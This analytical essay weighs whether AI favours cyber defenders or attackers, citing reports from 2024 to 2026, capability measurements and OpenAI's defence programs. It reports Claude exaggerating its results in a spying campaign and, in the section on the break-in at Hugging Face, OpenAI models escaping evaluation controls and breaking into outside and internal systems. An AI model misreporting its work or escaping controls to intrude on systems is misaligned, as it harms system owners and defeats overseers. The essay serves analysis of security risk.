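OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* on February 14, 2024. Knight recalled it as OpenAI's first report on state hackers, a joint effort with Microsoft, but misdated it to early 2023. OpenAI had closed the accounts of five groups, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used its models to translate documents, look up public information, fix code and write simple scripts. Three also produced text that OpenAI thought they would use for phishing. One Chinese group researched ways to hide running programs on a computer, and the Russian group read up on satellite communications and radar imaging. OpenAI concluded that its models gave such groups "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond existing tools.

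Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, gave a similar account in a keynote at the 2025 RSA Conference. According to a machine-written summary of the talk, *AI and Cybersecurity* (Joyce and Al Kuwaiti, 2025), state groups from more than 20 countries were using Google's Gemini to save time but had not invented new kinds of attack with it.

This supports Knight's claim for 2024 and perhaps early 2025. But AI companies can report only the misuse they detect on their own services, so their reports would miss a group that used its own computers to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. OpenAI's first report was also 22 months old when Knight cited it, and attackers' practices had changed by then.

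Adkins and colleagues reported that in July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered Russian malware that used a language model to generate its commands during the attack. In August, Anthropic described someone who had used its model Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much money to demand. Adkins and colleagues also pointed to Villager, a Chinese tool that uses a DeepSeek model to run whole chains of attack steps.

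The strongest evidence against Knight's argument came in November 2025, a month before the interview's release, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude for a large spying campaign. As *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarizes it, the attackers broke the operation into smaller tasks and automated 80–90% of it. Anthropic counted about 30 targets and a few successful break-ins. It also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by reporting stolen login details that did not work.

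The low success rate fits Knight's view that state hackers had achieved little, though a few successful break-ins can matter a great deal in espionage. But his view does not fit how far automation had advanced between 2024, when the hackers used AI to look things up and help write code, and late 2025, when one group had it carrying out most of its campaign. OpenAI's reports could hardly have revealed this campaign, because the attackers were using a competitor's model. Anthropic stopped them by closing their accounts, which nobody could have done if they had been running an open-weight model.

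Lohn seems to have become more worried as a result. In May he had called layered defenses promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. In December he warned in *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (Lohn, 2025) that such defenses might fail against attackers who adapt and operate at scale. Layers work partly because human attackers get tired, make mistakes or give up. If he is right, defenders can't rely as much on removing intruders after they get in.

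### The ten-month figure and OpenAI's warning

In July 2025 Knight gave an online talk on AI and cybersecurity. Its description, Techstrong TV's *Tracking Progress in AI for Cybersecurity* (2025), says that AI's cybersecurity capabilities were doubling every ten months, but not how they were measured. He may have meant the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study by Lyptus Research that measured hacking tasks this way and found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019.

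A doubling every ten months means growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If the figure describes the length of tasks that models can complete, a rise from one hour to about two hours and 20 minutes would take a year. This growth does not favor either side, since attackers and defenders can use many of the same models, but it makes the speed of adoption more important. A security team that takes a year to approve a new tool, test it and connect it to its systems may face attackers whose AI can do tasks twice as long.

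OpenAI was also worried about the trend, and on December 10, 2025, the day a16z released Knight's interview, it published *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025). The company was preparing as though each new model could reach a "High" level of cyber capability, which it defined as the ability either to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. GPT-5 had solved 27% of a set of capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden answer) in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November.

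The warning is compatible with the interview, since Knight was talking mainly about what had happened so far and OpenAI about future models. OpenAI planned to monitor users, train its models to refuse clearly harmful requests and give vetted defenders access to stronger capabilities, rather than assume that defenders would gain the advantage automatically. It also expected that people might be able to misuse any leading company's models, so its own restrictions could prevent only some of the misuse.

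OpenAI's Fouad Matin was more reassuring in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). He said the main danger came from models working for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible, and that "any defended environment" would catch these fairly easily. That agrees with Knight's point about throwing intruders out, but it doesn't apply to undefended environments. De la Garza had told Knight that he would like his local dentist to be as secure as his investment bank, but in 2025 the dentist was less secure.

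### Who has gained most so far

Knight offered no figures for his claim that most of the value goes to defenders. De la Garza suggested a reason: a company that advertises for someone to test its systems by attacking them gets hundreds of applicants, but may find only three really good defensive engineers. AI would then help most on the side with the greater shortage.

But criminals are short of skilled labor too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites earlier research which found that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, and that vulnerability researchers' skills went out of date in about three years. If AI can replace some of that labor, attackers can launch many more attacks. Adkins and colleagues made the same point more generally, arguing that an AI agent is useful to an attacker if it is better than a person in any one of speed, scale,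 scope or sophistication. This reasoning is very close to Knight's own argument from scarcity.

They went further and argued that AI could shift the balance, which already favored attackers, entirely to the attackers' side. Their evidence is mixed, and they called their own predictions about defense speculative. Several of their examples show AI doing defensive work, such as Google's Big Sleep, which found dozens of flaws in open-source projects. They also described the 54 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge as new, but the organizers had planted them. These cases show that AI was getting better at finding flaws, which Knight would accept. The malware and extortion cases are better evidence of what attackers had gained.

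Lohn considers what would happen if AI made all cyber activity much cheaper. Defenders would save more money because they spend more, but attackers could use their smaller savings to attack more often. Knight could therefore be right that defenders gain more value, even if break-ins increased.

Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, adds that the answer depends on the level being measured. In Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, he separates the balance into five levels, from one system facing one threat to cyberspace as a whole, where he sees attackers ahead. A company with Aardvark may become safer while the wider internet does not. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), he compares the near future to January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm led the investment bank where he worked to disconnect from the internet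 for a week while it patched. He thinks AI may again make widespread flaws the main cause of incidents.

Healey also hosted a public conversation with Knight in 2025. Fordham described it in advance as a discussion of what the security community must do to keep up, so that AI would strengthen its defenses rather than outpace them. This description is more cautious than the claim that defenders are already gaining the most.

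In April 2025, Knight joined Joyce and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, on an RSA Conference panel called *Shaping the Future of AI Security Through Collaboration*. A machine-written summary of what Jaffer, Clinton and colleagues said there reports a consensus that defenders were ahead but that their lead was shrinking fast. To keep it, they would need careful measurement, cooperation between companies and government, and continued investment in AI security tools. The summary doesn't reliably show what each speaker argued, but if it is right about the consensus, Knight's claim could soon stop being true.

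All three panelists worked for companies that sell AI and would gain business from investment in AI security tools. Knight had a more direct interest by December because he ran the Aardvark program. He used the a16z interview to invite open-source maintainers to try it, and the podcast's owner disclosed that it might hold investments in the companies discussed. Neither Knight nor OpenAI has much reason to publicize Aardvark's false alarms or any customers who stopped using it.

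That is a good reason to discount his judgment of where the value has gone, which rests on his own impression and a guess about what his colleagues think. It is a much weaker reason to doubt his reasoning that defenders can run their own automated searches or remove intruders, since anyone can check it. People with no such product to sell have reached similar conclusions. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, for example, argued in *Deception and Detection* (2025) that defenders have more to gain from automation because attacking requires creative deception, which AI models do poorly, while defending relies on recognizing patterns, which they do well. One weakness in his argument is that attackers can fool the defenders' models with planted cover stories, as Canale's test showed.

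## 2026: faster models and the test of Knight's claims

Knight appears to have said almost nothing in public about AI and cyber defense since he resigned from OpenAI. The exception is a short quotation in *Menlo's 2026 AI Cyber Summit* (2026), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures on a summit it held about a week later. He called AI tools "amazing for defense" and said it was "almost a moral duty" to use the opportunity. The firm, which invests in AI security companies, took a gloomier theme from the evening, that attackers were automating at scale what defenders still did by hand. That is compatible with Knight's earlier point that defenders can run as many automated attempts as attackers, since many defenders could do so and had not started.

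The public case for defenders has since come mainly from OpenAI and its co-founder Greg Brockman. It is unclear whether Knight agrees with it.

### Growth in hacking ability

Lyptus Research estimates a doubling time close to Knight's ten months for the period since 2019, but a much shorter one for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it had also shortened its estimate. All of these estimates track time horizons, but not all at the same success rate.

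| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

AISI gives models self-contained tasks that require them to find a weakness and exploit it. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates how long a task can take an expert before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare older and newer models, but this limit understates what the newer ones can do.

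The test then became too easy for two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did far better than either AISI trend predicted. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and also the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI therefore could not say how long a task these models could handle, or whether they had begun a faster trend. Both companies have released newer models since.

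These tests measure skills that attackers need. Defenders also need to find flaws, and often exploit one to prove that it is real, but the tests do not include writing a correct patch or noticing an intruder. AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also finished an attack on a second network in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. In both simulations, the model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending. The simulations therefore do not yet test Knight's best argument, which was that defenders can throw intruders out. AISI plans to add active defenses.

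Even a perfect measure of growth would not show whether attackers or defenders benefit. If Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is right, better tools favor attackers at first and defenders later. Faster growth could then shorten the period that favors attackers, but only if defenders search for vulnerabilities as hard as attackers do and users install the fixes.

### The defender's window

Greg Brockman argued in *The Defender's Window*, a blog post of August 2026, that defenders have a few months to pull ahead. OpenAI adopted the phrase in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, which described the window as a limited opportunity to strengthen protections before advanced hacking capabilities become widely available. In *The defender's window is closing*, OpenAI credits defenders with two structural advantages: they can give AI agents direct access to their own code,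 and they can use the strongest models before attackers get open-weight models that are as good.

A company with private code does have the first advantage. Its agent can read a web shop's code and see that a check is missing, while an outsider sees only the pages the shop sends out and has to guess. But anyone can read open-source code, so the volunteers Knight worried about most don't have this advantage. Companies that build open-source components into their products lose part of it.

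The second advantage is timing. Brockman put open-weight models "only a few months behind the frontier" in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group, measured the gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If the time horizon doubles every eight months, a lead of six and a half months lets defenders' best models handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as attackers' open-weight models can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the same lead lets them handle tasks about 2.6 times as long. These estimates are rough because Epoch and AISI use different measures, but they suggest that faster progress widens the capability gap without giving defenders more time to use it.

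Attackers also don't have to wait for open-weight models. The Chinese state group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using Claude itself. The lead helps defenders only once they get access to the model, which may be months after a lab finishes training it.

Brockman gave a small example of what defenders can do with an already public model. He asked ChatGPT Work, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the security of his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including settings that let other people forge emails from him. He thought many of the problems could not be exploited on their own. ChatGPT Work then spent about an hour fixing them, partly by clicking through the control panel of his hosting service. Brockman is a skilled programmer, but he said he would not have known offhand how to configure many of these settings.

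An attacker could try the same check on someone else's website, within any limits the model's developer enforces, and would probably find some of the same problems, but only the owner can give the agent access to the control panel. The example therefore fits Knight's claim that defenders benefit from AI that can write the fix as well as find the flaw, though a single static website is among the easiest cases for defenders.

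Brockman also expects more lasting changes. OpenAI has begun training models to write secure code, and he thinks that their skill at mathematical proof could make it practical to prove software secure. These changes could reduce the number of new flaws, but they would take much longer to help with the old code that most organizations already run.

### Who gets the strongest models early

In 2026, OpenAI began releasing its strongest cyber capabilities only to defenders it had vetted. It does this through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber and a family of products called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's general models for common defensive work, such as investigating a break-in or analyzing malware. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive tasks. By September, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak,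 according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

In April, OpenAI promised in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) to make AI-powered defense more widely available. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support, and aimed to have defenders use it within six months. The commitment is a thousand times the size of the grant program Knight promoted in 2023. OpenAI gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It did not say how much of the $1 billion is access to its own models, which costs OpenAI less to provide than the same amount in cash.

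OpenAI offered the money first in the United States and planned to extend the program to partner countries later. Defenders elsewhere therefore lose part of a lead that lasts only six or seven months. A small organization also needs somebody who knows that the program exists, can apply, and can act on what the model finds. OpenAI seems aware of this, since it launched a pilot with an organization that shares threat information among state and local governments. The pilot will train an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders. De la Garza's dentist is more likely to benefit indirectly, if the office's software supplier has access.

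Cost is another obstacle. When Alex Stamos, a well-known security executive, joined the AI coding company Cognition, he said that attackers run AI at almost no cost while defenders pay retail prices for the best models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday*. Cognition wants to sell cheaper AI security, so he has an interest in making this claim. But if he is right, defenders can afford fewer attempts than attackers, however capable the tools are. OpenAI's subsidy addresses this for some defenders for about six months.

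Others in the industry agree that defenders need to hurry. OpenAI counted 156 signatories to its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, including Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face. Many signatories sell AI or security products, so the list is better evidence of a shared worry than of how well the remedy works.

### What defenders have fixed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tried the remedy on its own systems. It declared an internal emergency and assigned more than 250 people to find and fix flaws across over 100 parts of its business. The group closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI turned the effort into what it calls a Defense Factory, in which agents search for flaws continuously and prepare fixes for people to review. The steps resemble Aardvark's, but an agent also works out which team owns the faulty system, and somebody checks that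 the fix has reached the running software.

The agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates. They reproduced 19.5% of the findings in running software. OpenAI put the false-positive rate after this step at 0.81%, which is impressive but covers only the reproduced findings. The findings the agents did not reproduce may include real flaws in services they couldn't set up properly, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many. It also left out the total number of findings, so the percentages don't show how many flaws it removed.

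Codex produced all the patches, and engineers later rolled back 0.53% of them, so they rarely caused serious trouble. It is harder to know how many fully fixed the vulnerability, since a wrong patch can pass automatic tests. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* also includes a chart of urgent and high-priority fixes over five weeks, with a note cautioning that "done" does not mean anyone had independently verified the fix in the running system.

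The staffing complicates Knight's argument from scarcity. He expected AI to relieve the shortage of skilled people, yet the company with perhaps the best access to AI in the world needed 250 of them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part. Part of their work was to build a system that would later need fewer people, so OpenAI may need this many only once, though a water utility couldn't provide that many even for a single project.

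OpenAI's everyday triage fits Knight's argument better. Brockman wrote that AI now sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. Knight had tried to automate this kind of work with GPT-3 in 2020, without success. Brockman did not say how many real attacks the AI dismisses, which is the most worrying error identified in the studies of AI triage.

OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* also describes how the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran agents over 128 code repositories and the financial software company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the agents' changes. Both companies have strong engineering teams and chose to publish their results, so they probably show what AI can do for defenders at its best.

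The largest count comes from Codex Security, Aardvark's successor. SecurityWeek reported that between March and June 2026 it processed more than 30 million commits, and human reviewers confirmed over 70,000 fixes. This is much better evidence than OpenAI's March count of warnings, because a person judged each fix. Another 500,000 findings were "resolved automatically", which could mean anything from a patch to a dismissed false alarm. Even if only the 70,000 count, Knight was right that AI could do repair work on a scale no security team could manage by hand.

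### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on an evaluation and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also got into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Brockman called the incident a watershed and admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. Some of the weaknesses the models used were previously unknown flaws, and others were not flaws in code, so a code scanner could not have eliminated all of them.

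The incident is strong evidence against the idea that having the best AI is enough to keep a company safe, since OpenAI had it and its systems were still vulnerable. It is less useful for judging the argument about the defender's window, because that argument assumes attackers have weaker models than defenders, and here the intruders were OpenAI's own research models. Brockman treated the break-in as a preview of what ordinary attackers will be able to do within months. If he is right, defenders who have not finished their repairs when the window closes will face attacks like this one.

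A Reuters investigation in November cited five people familiar with OpenAI who said employees had warned its leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The sources also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where it tests models. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, restricts access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

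One of the complaints bears on the first advantage in OpenAI's case, a defender's knowledge of its own code. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but AI agents can now search through it. The defender's advantage lasts only as long as the code stays private, and a spy or disloyal employee could use an agent to turn that knowledge against the company. OpenAI said that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one does not contain its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

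In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool, built to save employees time, to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

Neither Brockman nor OpenAI gave a count of criminal break-ins that used flaws found by AI. When OpenAI announced its subsidy, it mentioned recent attacks on American water systems but did not say whether AI was involved. This is the most important gap in the evidence from 2026. There are good figures for the flaws defenders have found and fixed, but none comparing them with those attackers have found and used.

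### Slow patches and rushed patches

Defenders were struggling to keep up with known flaws before the newest models arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that the public catalog gained more than 48,000 CVEs in 2025, or about 130 a day. After the August 2026 conferences, analysts on S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026) described fears that Mythos would lead to the disclosure of more flaws than anyone could fix in time.

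This affects open-source projects most. OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. OpenAI's Patch the Planet program therefore has a security engineer check each finding before it goes to a maintainer. Its first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues and dozens of merged patches, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). More patches may have followed, but even with expert help, finding flaws went faster than fixing them.

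Even OpenAI found a gap between merging patches and installing them in its own systems, where it controls both the code and the computers. It did not publish the average time from discovery to installed fix, which would be the most useful number for judging the defender's window.

In an invented example, defenders have a lead of six and a half months and spend the first two getting access, scanning their code and writing a patch. That leaves four and a half months for installation. Even with the same AI and the same patch, the share of machines still exposed when attackers catch up depends on how quickly the patch is installed. If half of the unpatched machines install it each month, as might happen with phones that update themselves, about 4% are still exposed. If it takes six months for half of them to install it, as it might in a water plant that can rarely shut down, 59% are still exposed.

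Releasing the patch can also increase the risk to those who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Faster AI makes this comparison quicker. The line "Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday" in Constantin's headline refers to the day each month when Microsoft releases security updates.

Installing patches faster has its own dangers. In November 2026 a series of outages hit large companies and US government agencies, including the National Security Agency. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The outage happened even though the agency has far more security experts than almost any other defender. Officials and the companies said there was no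 evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages or that they were connected.
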